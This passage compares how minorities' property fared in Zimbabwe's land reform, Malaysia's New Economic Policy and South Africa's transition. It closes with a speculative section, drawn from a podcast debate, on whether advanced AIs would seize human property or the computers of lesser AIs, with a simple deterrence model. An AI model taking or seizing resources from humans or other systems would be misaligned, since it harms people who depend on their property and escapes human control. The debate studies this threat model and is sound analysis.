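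Critics accused the researchers of attacking straw men. Scoones (2017) replied in *Four myths that continue to distort policy debate on land in Zimbabwe* that people kept repeating the claims he had tested. A more serious objection is that Masvingo was mostly cattle ranches. The highly capitalized farms that grew export crops were on the Highveld around Harare, where Scoones and colleagues agree that production collapsed. Southall also notes that three of the researchers had received land, which may have affected the team's political judgments, though he thinks the work would probably have been impossible without them.

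Southall suspects that the Masvingo figure understates elite capture nationwide. The ZimOnline investigation found that 2,200 well-connected people held nearly 5 million hectares, about half of the seized land, and that Mugabe and his wife had 14 farms. Nobody has confirmed the total, and it is hard to reconcile with official records, in which all the A2 farms together cover only 3.5 million hectares. The two studies are still compatible in one respect, since a few powerful people could have taken a large share of the land while most recipients were poor.

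### Farm workers and later victims

The seizures displaced about 150,000 farm workers, far more than the number of owners. Many of the workers were descended from migrants from neighboring countries and had no other home in Zimbabwe. Farm workers had tended to support the MDC, so the occupiers beat many of them and drove them out, and some ended up destitute in camps on the farms. Workers fared better in Masvingo, where the ranches employed few people, most of whom had homes nearby. Former farm workers headed 11.5 percent of households in the A1 villages there, and one had organized the occupation of the farm where he worked.

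The takings extended beyond white farmers. In 2005 the security forces demolished informal settlements in Harare and other towns, where many residents had voted for the opposition. A 2008 law required larger foreign- and white-owned companies to transfer 51 percent of their shares to black Zimbabweans, though the government enforced it unevenly and later repealed most of it. Scoones and colleagues found that politically connected people also seized land from some of the farmers resettled under the reform around the time of the 2008 election.

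### Compensation in bonds

In 2020, three years after the army removed Mugabe, his successor's government agreed to pay about 4,000 former farmers $3.5 billion for improvements to their farms, but nothing for the land itself. The government wanted to borrow abroad again and needed its creditors' goodwill.

The government had paid about $508 million by October 2026, according to *White Zimbabwean Farmers Reportedly Return 25 Years After Mugabe Seizures* (The Zimbabwean, 2026). Only $12.6 million of this was cash, about a third of a cent for each dollar promised. The rest was in government bonds, so the farmers still depended on the state that had taken their farms. The deputy finance minister said they had accepted the bonds freely, though after two decades without payment they had little bargaining power. *Zimbabwe readies new policy that will entrench property rights* (The Zimbabwean, 2026)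 reports that in November the finance minister gave a higher total of $800 million in cash and treasury bills.

Owners from countries with investment treaties did much better. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe Pays U.S.$40m in Compensation to BIPPA-Protected Former White Farmers* (2026) reports that the government had paid $40 million (31 percent) of the $130.5 million that owners of 93 treaty-protected farms were claiming, and planned to pay the rest by 2028. Most of these owners were Dutch, Swiss or German. Four other owners withdrew their claims to seek the return of their titles instead.

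About 400 white farmers now work the land again in joint ventures with black landholders, and another 400 never left but farm smaller areas than before. The former owners among them have not recovered their title deeds.

The government has promised deeds to the resettled farmers so they can borrow against their land. In September 2026 the lands ministry's top official, Prosper Matondi, told legislators that it was having "enormous problems" starting the program. Seven kinds of permit were in circulation, and banks had rejected the 99-year leases issued to some farmers from 2006. He added that new permits would have an expiry date. One legislator asked whether he wanted to steal people's land, as allAfrica's *'Do You Want to Steal People's Land?'* (2026) recounts. In November the lands minister said a policy to secure the new farmers' rights was in its final draft and that he expected the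 cabinet to approve it by the end of the year.

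## Malaysia's New Economic Policy

Malaysia's Chinese were a far larger minority than Zimbabwe's white farmers, and they kept most of their property. After deadly riots in 1969, the government set out to raise the Malays' share of business within 20 years without making anyone else poorer. This was possible because the economy was growing quickly and foreigners owned most of the corporate sector. The Chinese share of corporate wealth rose too, but Chinese Malaysians missed out on university places and public jobs, and lost some control over their companies.

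### Wealth and power at independence

Malaya won independence from Britain in 1957 and became part of the federation of Malaysia in 1963. In 1970 Malays were a little over half of the peninsula's population, Chinese about 35 percent and Indians about 10 percent. Chinese business was widespread, but Heng (1996), in *Chinese Responses to Malay Hegemony in Peninsular Malaysia 1957-96*, points out that British firms dominated the economy. Chinese entrepreneurs were mostly middlemen for British capital, and most Chinese were low-paid workers. Even so, only 26 percent of Chinese households were poor in 1970, compared with 65 percent of Malay and other indigenous households.

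Before independence, the main Malay party, UMNO, reached a bargain with its ally, the Malaysian Chinese Association (MCA). The MCA accepted special rights for Malays and Malay as the only national language. In return, Chinese born in the country would be citizens, and the constitution would bar Parliament from restricting business solely to reserve it for Malays. The first prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, promised verbally to review the special rights after 15 years and eventually end them.

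In the May 1969 election, the governing coalition's share of the vote fell from 58.5 to 45 percent, and opposition parties with mainly Chinese support gained seats. Supporters of both sides demonstrated in the streets of Kuala Lumpur, and on May 13 Malays and Chinese began killing one another. The official death toll was 196, including 143 Chinese and 25 Malays, but other estimates are several times higher. Fires left thousands homeless, most of them Chinese.

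The government suspended Parliament and ruled by emergency decree until February 1971. When Parliament returned, it amended the constitution to stop anyone, including its own members, from publicly questioning the Malays' special position. The review the Tunku had promised never took place.

### The promise that nobody would lose

Officials disagreed over how far the state should intervene. In *The New Economic Policy*, Lee Hwok Aun describes how the new Department of National Unity pressed for vigorous action on racial inequality, while the older planning agency preferred to rely on growth. Tan Siew Sin, the finance minister and MCA leader, and Thong Yaw Hong, a senior planner, softened the early drafts. The final policy of July 1971 aimed to reduce poverty among all races and to end the link between race and occupation. The government promised that "no group will experience any loss or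 feel any sense of deprivation".

The policy later set targets for company ownership. The intended beneficiaries were Bumiputera ("sons of the soil"), meaning Malays and other indigenous peoples. The table combines figures from the Malaysian government's *Dasar Pembangunan Baru*, a 1991 review of the policy, with share capital totals from Torii (1997), *The New Economic Policy and the United Malays National Organization*. Values are in billions of ringgit.

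| Owners | Share in 1970 | Target for 1990 | Share in 1990 | Value in 1970 | Value in 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera | 2.4% | 30% | 20.3% | 0.13 | 22.3 |
| Other Malaysians, mainly Chinese | 32.3% | 40% | 46.2% | 1.7 | 50.8 |
| Foreigners | 63.3% | 30% | 25.1% | 3.3 | 27.6 |
| Nominee companies | 2.0% | Included above | 8.4% | 0.1 | 9.2 |

Nominee companies hold shares on behalf of other people, and the planners counted them with "other Malaysians" when they set the 40 percent target. Under the plan, the foreign share would fall by 33.3 percentage points, of which Bumiputera would gain 27.6 and other Malaysians 5.7.

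The planners expected total share capital to grow by 14.5 percent a year, or about fifteenfold over the 20 years. Foreigners' holdings could then grow from 3.3 billion ringgit to about 24 billion even as their share halved. Growth of 3.8 percent a year would have kept the value of their holdings from falling. If the economy had not grown, foreigners would have had to give up more than half of what they owned.

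Share capital actually grew by 16.3 percent a year. The foreign share fell by 38.2 percentage points. Bumiputera gained 17.9 of those points, other Malaysians 13.9 and nominee companies 6.4. Bumiputera missed their target by almost ten points, while the Chinese alone ended with 44.9 percent of share capital.

These values overstate how much richer the owners became. They are based on the face value of shares, so they rise when owners put new money into a company. They are also not adjusted for inflation, and consumer prices more than doubled over the period. Some Chinese owners may not have gained even though the Chinese share of ownership rose.

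The Chinese share could rise only because foreigners owned so much at the start. If Chinese and other non-Bumiputera Malaysians had also owned the foreigners' shares, the 30 percent target would have cut their stake from about 98 to 70 percent. With fifteenfold growth, their holdings would still have grown more than tenfold, but they would probably have resisted the policy much harder.

### Licenses, shares and quotas

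UMNO's leaders were at first divided over whether to force companies to comply. In June 1972 the trade minister, Khir Johari, an ally of the Tunku, said the government did not intend to make companies reserve half their shares. Torii finds that over the next few years, younger politicians who wanted to compel companies by law, including the future prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, gained control. Tan Siew Sin resigned in 1974, and UMNO took all the main economic ministries.

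The Industrial Coordination Act followed in 1975. Manufacturers needed a license, and to get one they had to meet targets for Bumiputera ownership, employment and distributors. Lee reports that the law initially exempted only firms with less than 100,000 ringgit in share capital, so it covered most Chinese manufacturers. After Chinese businesses protested, the government raised the limit to 500,000 ringgit in 1977.

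An owner's loss depended on the price of the new shares. Suppose a family firm is worth 700,000 ringgit and must issue enough new shares to give Bumiputera investors 30 percent. If they pay the full price of 300,000, the firm is worth a million and the family's 70 percent is still worth 700,000. If they pay only 150,000, the firm is worth 850,000 and the family's stake falls to 595,000, a loss of 15 percent. Regulators often set the price of new shares below their market value.

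Few Malays could afford many shares, so state agencies used public money to buy shares and hold them in trust. The largest agency, Permodalan Nasional Berhad, dates from 1978. In September 1981 it took control of Guthrie, a British plantation company, by buying shares on the London Stock Exchange in a single morning. The British owners received the market price. A linked fund then sold small units to Malay savers. In 1990 individual Bumiputera directly owned only 8.2 percent of all share capital, and funds and agencies held the rest of the Bumiputera stake.

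The government also reserved university places, public jobs, contracts and business permits for Bumiputera. Economic growth creates new companies, but it did less to offset the losses other groups suffered from these reservations, because a medical school place that goes to one applicant isn't available to another. Lee therefore thinks the government could never have kept its promise that no group would lose. University quotas outlasted much of the pressure on small manufacturers.

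Many more Malays moved into modern jobs. The Bumiputera share of manufacturing employment rose from 28.9 percent in 1970 to 49.1 percent in 1990. Their share of professional and technical jobs rose from 47.2 to 61.8 percent, though many of these jobs were in teaching and nursing. They held only 31.3 percent of managerial jobs, against a target of 49.3 percent. The share of peninsular households in poverty fell from 49.3 to about 15 percent, slightly better than planned. Growth alone would have reduced poverty considerably, so these figures do not show how much the policy achieved.

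### Disputes over the ownership figures

The government still justifies the policy by the gap between the Bumiputera share of ownership and 30 percent, so much depends on how officials measure ownership. They count shares at face value, although a share in a successful company may be worth many times that. ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, notes that the planners left out shares owned by the government. These were only 0.5 percent of the total at the start but later became a very large holding.

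In 2006 a Malaysian think tank estimated that Bumiputera held 45 percent of shares, compared with the official figure of about 19 percent. It counted shares at market value and attributed most state-linked holdings to Bumiputera. The government rejected the estimate, the think tank withdrew it, and the researcher in charge resigned. The higher figure depends on treating Malays as the owners of state companies, which is questionable because ordinary Malays cannot sell their stake or choose the managers.

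Changes in classification also affect the Chinese figures. In Torii's table, the Chinese share rises from 33.4 percent in 1985 to 44.9 percent in 1990. But the 1985 figures include a category for "locally controlled companies", with a share of 11.8 percent, and the 1990 figures do not include this category, so most of the apparent rise probably came from reclassification.

### Patronage, proxies and departures

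Mahathir, who became prime minister in 1981, wanted to create Malay millionaires. According to *New economic policy 50 looking back and forward*, he did this by concentrating corporate wealth in the hands of individuals he selected. The state sold companies to some of them and gave them valuable contracts. Several of these businesses failed in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, and *Scaling the heights of corporate Malaysia* describes how state investment companies ended up with the controlling stakes.

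Simon Johnson and Todd Mitton (2003) estimated the value of political connections during that crisis. Firms connected to leading politicians lost about $60 billion in market value between July 1997 and August 1998, and Johnson and Mitton attributed roughly 9 percent of the loss to the falling value of those connections. In September 1998 Mahathir dismissed his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, and the government imposed capital controls. Firms connected to Mahathir himself gained about $5 billion that month, and Johnson and Mitton attributed around a third of the gain to the rising value of their connections.

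Many ordinary beneficiaries sold their shares soon after receiving them. Prime Minister Najib Razak said in 2009 that companies had allocated 54 billion ringgit in shares to Bumiputera investors since 1984, and that Bumiputeras still held only 2 billion of it. Selling brought these investors a quick profit but left the ownership gap open, which became a reason for further allocations.

Chinese owners adapted through what Malaysians call "Ali Baba" arrangements, in which a Malay partner lends his name to obtain a license or contract and a Chinese partner runs the business. The Chinese partner pays a fee and keeps control, while the Malay partner learns little about the trade. These partnerships suggest that the Chinese owners' skills were still valuable. During the recession of the mid-1980s, Bumiputera made up a small part of the business community but about 40 percent of declared bankrupts.

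Other owners moved their money abroad. The government estimated that 2.45 billion ringgit left the country from 1976 to 1978, equal to about 16 percent of all share capital in 1975. Not all of this money belonged to Chinese owners, and some would have left anyway.

Skilled people left too. The World Bank estimated in 2011 that about a million Malaysians lived abroad, roughly a third of them with higher education. Ethnic Chinese made up almost 90 percent of those in Singapore. Emigrants who answered the Bank's survey cited better careers most often, but a majority also mentioned social injustice. Singapore's higher wages would have attracted many emigrants under any policy.

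The cost to the economy as a whole is hard to measure. Output grew by 6.7 percent a year from 1971 to 1990, below the planned 8 percent but above the 6 percent of the 1960s. Investment became less productive. Each additional ringgit of annual output took 3.4 ringgit of investment in the 1970s and 4.9 in the 1980s. The government blamed big infrastructure projects and heavy industry, and admitted that many state enterprises had lost money.

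### Why there was no expulsion

Malaysia had more than three million Chinese, most of them citizens, and no country was likely to take them all. Uganda's Asians, by comparison, were less than 1 percent of the population when Amin expelled them. Trying to expel Malaysia's Chinese could have started a civil war, since a mainly Chinese communist movement had already fought one insurgency and still had guerrillas on the Thai border. Large minorities have been expelled elsewhere. Czechoslovakia expelled nearly three million Germans, almost a third of the people in the Czech lands, after the Second World War, but Germany had just been defeated and the victorious powers had approved the transfer.

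The Chinese also had allies in government. The MCA helped write the 1971 promise against losses, and UMNO still relied on Chinese votes in many districts after it took over the economic ministries. The MCA could not stop the Industrial Coordination Act, but Chinese protests led the government to weaken it within two years. In Zimbabwe, by contrast, white farmers had backed the ruling party's main rival.

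Brown argues in *Balancing the Risks of Corrective Surgery* that Chinese Malaysians generally tolerated the policy's redistribution while the economy was growing fast, and that the recession of the mid-1980s sharpened their grievances. Ethnic tension rose, and in October 1987 the police detained more than 100 people without trial, including opposition politicians and campaigners for Chinese schools. Yet the government relaxed the ownership rules during this period instead of seizing more, because it needed private investors to revive the economy.

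The government also needed taxes from Chinese business. Development spending rose eightfold between the 1971–75 and 1981–85 plans, and the state was buying shares instead of confiscating them. Oil gave the government another source of money from the mid-1970s, which might have made it less dependent on Chinese business. But oil prices collapsed in 1986, around the time the government loosened the rules.

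The policy also meant that UMNO would lose from a general seizure of Chinese property, because the party's supporters were acquiring shares, jobs and contracts in an economy that Chinese firms helped to run. Indonesia's elite had a similar stake in the businesses of its Chinese partners, but this did not protect Chinese shopkeepers from rioters in 1998.

### The policy after 1990

The New Economic Policy formally ended in 1990, but its successor kept the 30 percent target without a deadline. The Bumiputera share fell during the 1990s, and the government set a new deadline of 2010, according to its *Pembasmian Kemiskinan dan Penyusunan Semula Masyarakat*, a chapter on poverty and restructuring in a later plan. In Chan's *Malaysian equity in hands of more foreigners than locals*, the political economist Edmund Terence Gomez puts the shares in 2008 at 21.9 percent for Malays, 34.9 percent for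 Chinese and 37.9 percent for foreigners. By then, foreigners had regained much of the share they had lost.

Najib removed some ownership requirements in 2009 and promised in 2010 to base assistance on need instead of race, but programs for Bumiputera continued. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's government has one called PuTERA35, which Malay Mail (2025) says aims for participation, ownership and dominance in strategic sectors. It calls for Bumiputera companies to produce 31 percent of national output by 2035. However, The Star's *Target for Bumiputera contributions to GDP to reach 31% by 2035* (2026) reports that the economy minister, Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir, will review the figure. *PuTERA35 sasar sumbang 31 peratus KDNK menjelang 2035* (Nizam, 2026) reports that he also said participation and ownership are no longer enough and the focus must move to economic control.

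The government has recently both loosened and tightened its Bumiputera ownership rules. In September 2026 the education ministry dropped the 30 percent requirement for some private education institutions (The Straits Times, *Malaysia removes bumiputera equity requirement for some private education institutions*, 2026). Akmal linked the change to a 2009 cabinet decision (Abdul Malik, *Ekuiti Bumiputera IPS*, 2026). Companies buying property from state-linked firms had to be 50 percent Bumiputera-owned until October, when the government returned the requirement to 30 percent after consulting those affected (Malaysiakini, *Govt reverses 50pct bumi equity rule for companies that want to buy*, 2026). That month a former head of a government agency said no study had shown that the 30 percent rule helped Bumiputera, and warned that it could encourage ownership by proxy (Kamaruzaman, *No study shows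 30pct equity rule helps bumiputera, says ex-govt agency chief*, 2026).

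## Minority property in South Africa's transition

White South Africans, unlike Malaysia's Chinese, controlled the army, and they gave up their monopoly of political power in 1994 only after negotiating terms for their property, jobs and pensions. They have kept most of their wealth since. It is harder to tell how much those terms contributed, because the new government also had strong economic reasons not to take that wealth.

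### What each side could do in 1990

In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk legalized the African National Congress (ANC), the main party of the black majority, and freed its leader, Nelson Mandela. Whites were about 13 percent of the population but received more than half of all personal income. They commanded the strongest army in the region, held nearly all senior civil service posts and owned most commercial farmland. A few white-controlled conglomerates dominated the stock exchange. Apartheid had kept most black people out of good schools and skilled jobs, so the mines, banks and power stations could not have run for long without white engineers and managers.

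The ANC's guerrillas had no prospect of defeating that army, but the majority could make the country very costly to govern. About 300,000 black miners went on strike for three weeks in 1987. Foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans in 1985, forcing the government to suspend repayments, and the US Congress imposed sanctions in 1986.

A civil war against a modern army, followed by the flight of most of the country's engineers, could plausibly have destroyed more income than whites received. Under the revolution condition described earlier, this gave the majority reason to negotiate.

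Mandela said in 1990 that nationalizing the mines, banks and monopoly industries was ANC policy. He had changed his mind by early 1992, after foreign leaders and businesspeople at the World Economic Forum in Davos told him nationalization would drive investors away.

### The terms of the settlement

Joe Slovo, a Communist leader allied with the ANC, argued in 1992 that the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy and proposed that it share power for a fixed period and protect civil servants' jobs and pensions. Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with 20 could claim cabinet posts. De Klerk's National Party won 82 seats in 1994, and he became a deputy president. The arrangement was due to last five years, but his party left the government after two. The job guarantees mattered more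 than power-sharing at the time, because white officials, soldiers and police could have obstructed the handover.

The property clause, section 25 of the final constitution, has no expiry date. South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) reproduces it in full. The state may expropriate property only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and subject to compensation that the parties have agreed on or a court has decided or approved. The amount must be "just and equitable". Market value is one of five listed factors, along with the property's current use, the history of its acquisition, past state subsidies and the purpose of the expropriation.

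The same clause, section 25, counts land reform as being in the public interest, requires the state to widen access to land, and entitles people who lost property under racially discriminatory laws after June 19, 1913, to get it back or receive other redress. Zimbabwe's white farmers had a stronger guarantee of payment, but it lasted only ten years. Changing section 25 requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces.

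The constitution also required the central bank to protect the value of the currency and to act independently of the government. This reassured people with savings and bonds, because a government can destroy the value of both by printing money, without seizing anything.

A new Constitutional Court could strike down laws that broke these promises. It also had to check the final constitution against 34 principles the parties had agreed on before the election, so the ANC could not freely rewrite the bargain after winning. In September 1996 the court sent the first draft back, but it rejected complaints that the property clause gave owners too little protection.

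The court has since read the clause narrowly in at least one important case. A 2002 law put all minerals under state custody, and holders of unused mining rights lost them unless they successfully applied for new ones. In 2013 the court ruled that a company that had lost its coal rights this way was owed no compensation, because the state had not acquired the rights for itself and so had not expropriated them.

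### The provinces as a bargaining tool

Inman and Rubinfeld argue in *Understanding the Democratic Transition in South Africa* that a federal system protected the rich from the heaviest possible taxes. The majority sets tax rates through the national government, but provinces run the schools and hospitals that poor people use. If the rich govern a province, they can respond to a punitive tax by letting those services decline. Inman and Rubinfeld call this mutual threat a "hostage game".

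Suppose moderate taxes give poor households benefits worth 100 a year. The heaviest taxes would give them 140 in the first year but only 80 a year afterward, because the provinces would retaliate. If the government values a benefit received next year at 90 percent of the same benefit received now, keeping the bargain is worth a total of 1,000 and breaking it is worth 860, so the government keeps it. If it values next year's benefit at only 50 percent, keeping the bargain is worth 200 and breaking it is worth 220, so the government breaks it.

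Inman and Rubinfeld fitted their model to the South African economy at the time of the transition and found that the bargain could hold for plausible levels of patience. In an early version, they calculated that the old elite would prefer democracy to apartheid if it discounted future income by less than 12.8 percent a year. In *Federal Institutions and the Democratic Transition*, they considered the bargain less secure under Jacob Zuma, the populist who became president in 2009.

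The weak point is that the rich have governed so few provinces. In 1994 the National Party won only the Western Cape, and a Zulu party won KwaZulu-Natal. The Western Cape now has about an eighth of the country's people. If only an eighth of poor households in the example lived under a hostile provincial government, retaliation would lower the average benefit to poor households from 140 to about 132. That is still well above 100, so even a very patient government would gain by breaking the bargain.

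From 2004 to 2009 ANC premiers led all nine provinces, so the rich had no provincial government through which to retaliate. Yet the national government cut the company tax rate from 30 to 28 percent and left the top income tax rate at 40 percent. The top income tax rate rose to 45 percent under Zuma, when the Democratic Alliance (DA), which draws most of its votes from whites and other minorities, was governing the Western Cape. Both changes are the opposite of what the model predicts.

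Provinces have also had less to withhold over time. They depend on the national government for nearly all their money, and in 2006 a national agency took over the payment of pensions and child grants. Courts can also limit them. In 2015 the Western Cape agreed to sell a public site that campaigners wanted for housing in an expensive part of Cape Town. Gumede, Hall and Subramany report in *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means* that the Constitutional Court held the province and the city to their duty under section 25 to provide fairer access to land.

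The DA gained more influence in 2024, when the ANC lost its majority in the national election and brought the DA into a coalition government.

### Land, income and shares since 1994

In 1994 the ANC promised to redistribute 30 percent of white-owned farmland within five years, and it later moved the deadline to 2014. Official programs had transferred only about a tenth by the late 2010s. The agricultural economists Johann Kirsten and Wandile Sihlobo put the figure closer to a quarter, but they include land that black farmers bought privately, land the state bought and kept, and claims it settled in cash. A government audit in 2017 found that whites owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals, though companies and trusts owned much of the country's other farmland.

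The Association for Rural Advancement (2026), a land rights group that wants to reduce compensation, told the High Court that small budgets, a lack of state capacity, weak political will and confused policies had slowed land reform more than compensation had. The state has usually spent less than 1 percent of its budget on land reform.

The income gap between races has narrowed a little. Statistics South Africa found that white households earned about six times as much as black African households on average in 2011, and a little under five times as much in 2022–23. Wealth is more unequal than income. Aroop Chatterjee, Léo Czajka and Amory Gethin estimate that the richest tenth of adults own about 86 percent of wealth, and find no sign that this share fell between 1993 and 2017. Some of the richest are now black, but Grieve Chelwa and colleagues estimate that the typical black household has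 about 5 percent of the wealth of the typical white one.

Black economic empowerment is the policy of increasing black ownership and management of business. Firms earn points for black shareholders, managers and suppliers, and for training, with full marks for ownership when black shareholders hold just over 25 percent of the firm. A firm with few points may lose government contracts or licenses, but it keeps its property. White-owned companies began selling stakes to black investors before the 1994 election, and several of the buyers were prominent in the ANC. Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's chief negotiator, became one of the country's richest businessmen before he became president.

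Most buyers had little capital, so they borrowed the money to buy shares and expected to repay it from dividends and rising share prices. An investor who borrowed 100 million rand owed more than the shares were worth if their value fell to 80 million, and many early deals collapsed this way when the market crashed in 1998. The stock exchange estimated that black South Africans held 23 percent of its hundred largest companies at the end of 2013, including 13 percent through pension funds and similar savings. White South Africans held about 22 percent and foreigners 39 percent.

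### The Expropriation Act

Ramaphosa announced in January 2025 that he had signed a new expropriation law to replace one from 1975. It lets the state pay nothing for land in some cases, if that is just and equitable in all the circumstances. The law lists four examples:

- The owner does not use the land and holds it mainly in the hope that its price will rise.
- A public body holds land that it does not need and got for free.
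- The owner has abandoned the land.
- The land is worth no more than the state has already spent on buying or improving it.

The list is not exhaustive. A separate provision covers labor tenants, who work for a landowner in return for a place to live and farm. When a tenant claims that land, a court or arbitrator may decide that the owner should receive no compensation.

Supporters say the law only spells out what section 25 already permits. The Association for Rural Advancement points out that "may" leaves the decision to each case, so at worst the provisions are superfluous. It also argues that landowners who benefited from unpaid work for generations should not receive public money as well. AfriForum, which campaigns for Afrikaners' interests, answers that the tenants were compensated with the right to live on and use the land. The association replies that the tenants could hardly have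 agreed to this freely, since racial land laws had left them no alternative.

AfriForum, the DA and the Institute of Race Relations, a classical liberal think tank, challenged the law in court. The constitution requires compensation, and they argue that zero does not count. Nemakonde (2026) reported in *Expropriation Act* that a lawyer for the state told them not to interpret the constitution with a dictionary. The challengers also object to rules that they say restrict owners' access to the courts. The two sides are closer on some procedural flaws. According to AfriForum (2026), the president proposed that judges repair the text by reading in missing words, while AfriForum mainly wants them to declare the provisions invalid.

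Three judges in Cape Town heard five days of argument in August 2026 on whether the Expropriation Act is constitutional (Hawker, *Unpacked*, 2026). The case has divided the coalition. Dean Macpherson, the minister who must carry out the law, belongs to the DA and took no legal position on it, and the judges asked whether that was a political decision (SABC News, *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in expropriation case*, 2026). Days later the DA declared a formal dispute within the government (Diarra, *Wrangle Over Expropriation Act Risks Sinking South Africa's Government of National Unity*, 2026). The law had not come into force by March 2026. If the High Court finds any of it unconstitutional, its order will have no effect until the Constitutional Court confirms it.

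In February 2025, without waiting for property to be seized under the Expropriation Act, President Trump ordered a halt to US aid to South Africa and offered refuge to Afrikaners. He cited both the law and South Africa's genocide case against Israel. The first 59 Afrikaners arrived that May, according to Engineering News' *AfriForum challenges constitutionality of Expropriation Act in court*. White landowners thus have an outside protector that most resident minorities lacked. However, the American measures hurt many South Africans who had no say in the law, including patients at clinics that US aid had supported.

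Courts still rule against the state in ordinary cases. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal (2026) sided with a property fund against the national roads agency. In May it found that the city of Tshwane had no authority to expropriate a site whose occupiers the city was supposed to rehouse elsewhere. Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law* (2026) explains the Tshwane case.

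### Guarantees or mobile capital

On one reading, the constitution protected white property. The best evidence for this is the ANC's failed attempt in December 2021 to amend section 25 to allow expropriation without compensation. The amendment got 204 votes and needed 267. The Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical party that wants all land under state custody, voted against it because it did not go far enough. The ANC could have passed the amendment alone if it had needed only an ordinary majority.

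The other reading is that mobile capital and the fear of economic collapse protected the owners, and the guarantees formalized a decision the ANC had already made. Mandela had turned against nationalization more than a year before the parties agreed on a property clause. After the 2004 election, the ANC held 279 seats, enough to amend section 25 without any other party's help, so the clause could not have stopped it from seizing property in those years. The ANC did not amend it. Zimbabwe was collapsing at the time, a warning of the damage a mass seizure could do.

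Besides relying on the constitution, owners moved wealth abroad. Seeraj Mohamed and Kade Finnoff estimate that capital flight averaged about 5 percent of national output a year from 1980 to 1993 and about 9 percent from 1994 to 2000. Several of the largest companies moved their main stock market listings to London in the late 1990s, with the government's permission. After the currency fell sharply in 1996, the government adopted a program of smaller deficits and privatization to win investors back.

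Mobility cannot be the whole explanation, because farmers did not lose far more than shareholders, even though farmland cannot be moved and farming was less than a twentieth of the economy. The government did take unused mineral rights, which are just as immobile, without paying for them. It may have spared the farms because they fed the cities and farmers owed money to the banks, or because its own supporters cared more about jobs, houses and grants than about land. A general seizure of company shares would also have taken savings from many of those supporters, including teachers and nurses, because the pension fund for government employees is the largest investor on the stock exchange.

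## Whether human owners of capital would be protected from AIs

White South Africans kept most of their wealth partly because the economy needed their skills and needed their capital to stay in the country. After full automation, human owners of capital would have no skills that AIs needed, and perhaps nowhere to take their money. The main argument that AIs would respect human property anyway is that they would fear one another. This argument works only if AIs see a seizure of human property as a danger to their own.

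### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Guive Assadi proposes that any AI with lasting goals should be free to earn wages, sign contracts and own land, shares and bonds. Nobody would own the AIs, but humans would keep their other property, including companies that supply AIs with chips and data. He thinks AIs with this stake in the law would leave humans alone even if humans did no work.

Daniel Filan, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, questioned Assadi's comparison to Alaska. A Californian can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, but a working AI might see little resemblance between itself and an idle human. If AIs took property only from those who produced nothing, AIs with jobs would keep theirs.

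Assadi answered that no AI would keep its job forever. Suppose the least capable AIs still do useful work. Better ones will eventually replace them, and the replaced AIs will then live on their savings, as humans do. If they have helped make it acceptable to rob those who don't work, they have put their own savings at risk.

Most groups that seized a minority's property did not worry about later being in that minority's position. Amin's soldiers, for example, knew they would never become Asian. AIs may expect to become obsolete, much as nearly everyone expects to grow old.

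How strongly this would restrain an AI depends on how soon it expects to become obsolete and how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and AIs would divide it in proportion to what they already have. One AI will become obsolete in n years, and it values income a year from now at a fraction δ of the same income today. Robbing humans creates a probability p that other AIs will take everything it owns once it is obsolete. It does better to leave humans alone if

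p × δ^n > h.

With δ at 0.9, the probability p must be higher than this:

| | Obsolete in 3 years | Obsolete in 10 years | Obsolete in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own 20% of wealth | 27% | 57% | No probability is high enough |
| Humans own 2% of wealth | 3% | 6% | 47% |

In this example, humans are safer when AI progress is fast, because each AI will soon be idle itself and need the rule that protects the idle. Humans are also safer when they own less. The example leaves out the losses from a fight and the damage to investment, which would give AIs further reasons not to expropriate humans.

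The weak point is p. Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that AIs would take human property while respecting one another's, which implies that p would be close to zero. The takers could define their victims as humans rather than as the unemployed, so an obsolete AI would still be safe.

Assadi doubts that AIs would divide the world this way. He expects humans and many kinds of AI to work in the same organizations, so rival coalitions would each include both. He thinks denying AIs rights would unite them against humans, and notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people. The American statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI separate humans from AIs in this way.

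The case histories offer some support to both sides. Seizures did spread to new victims in Uganda, Zimbabwe, the Soviet Union and China, but few of the people who took part seem to have expected it. AIs might be better at predicting whether a seizure would spread. That would make them more cautious if it was likely to spread, and bolder if they could see that it would stop with humans.

### AIs that never become obsolete

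Filan pointed out that progress might end once AIs were as efficient as physics allows, leaving the last generation with no successors to fear. Assadi replied that changes in fashion and in how companies organize themselves could still put an AI out of work. He also asked why humans could not stay useful through endless upgrades if AIs could. Filan thought upgrading humans would be much harder, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify and nobody designed the human brain.

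Assadi also answered that the best AIs might still need lesser AIs. Suppose the best AIs do 60 percent of the work, lesser AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. If the best AIs robbed humans, the lesser ones might fear the same treatment and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan objected that the best AIs could then seize the lesser AIs' computers and run more copies of themselves on them. Americans who conquered Alaska could not fill it with copies of themselves, so conquest would tempt AIs more than it tempts humans.

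Assadi said that the lesser AIs might wreck their computers first, and that a computer is easier to ruin than a field. If the economy always needs small, cheap models for simple work, destroying the current ones would also achieve little, because the victors would have to build more. Both agreed that nobody knows how well AIs could protect valuable computers from sabotage. Soviet peasants lost their farms even though they did great damage by slaughtering their animals.

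Filan also worried that one breach would set off others. He imagined each AI having a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating somebody. If 100 such AIs acted independently, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least one did it, and with 500 the chance would be 92 percent. Assadi conceded that a chain reaction was possible but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it. He said the US government should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land in the same way, but Filan observed that it is hard to see who could have policed President Jackson.

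### Ants, pigs and the ice-cream seller

Humans take what they want from animals, and AIs might come to see humans the way humans see animals. Assadi argues that people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot talk to them. If people could, they might hire ants to clean the insides of pipes. AIs can talk to humans, so he does not think the comparison holds.

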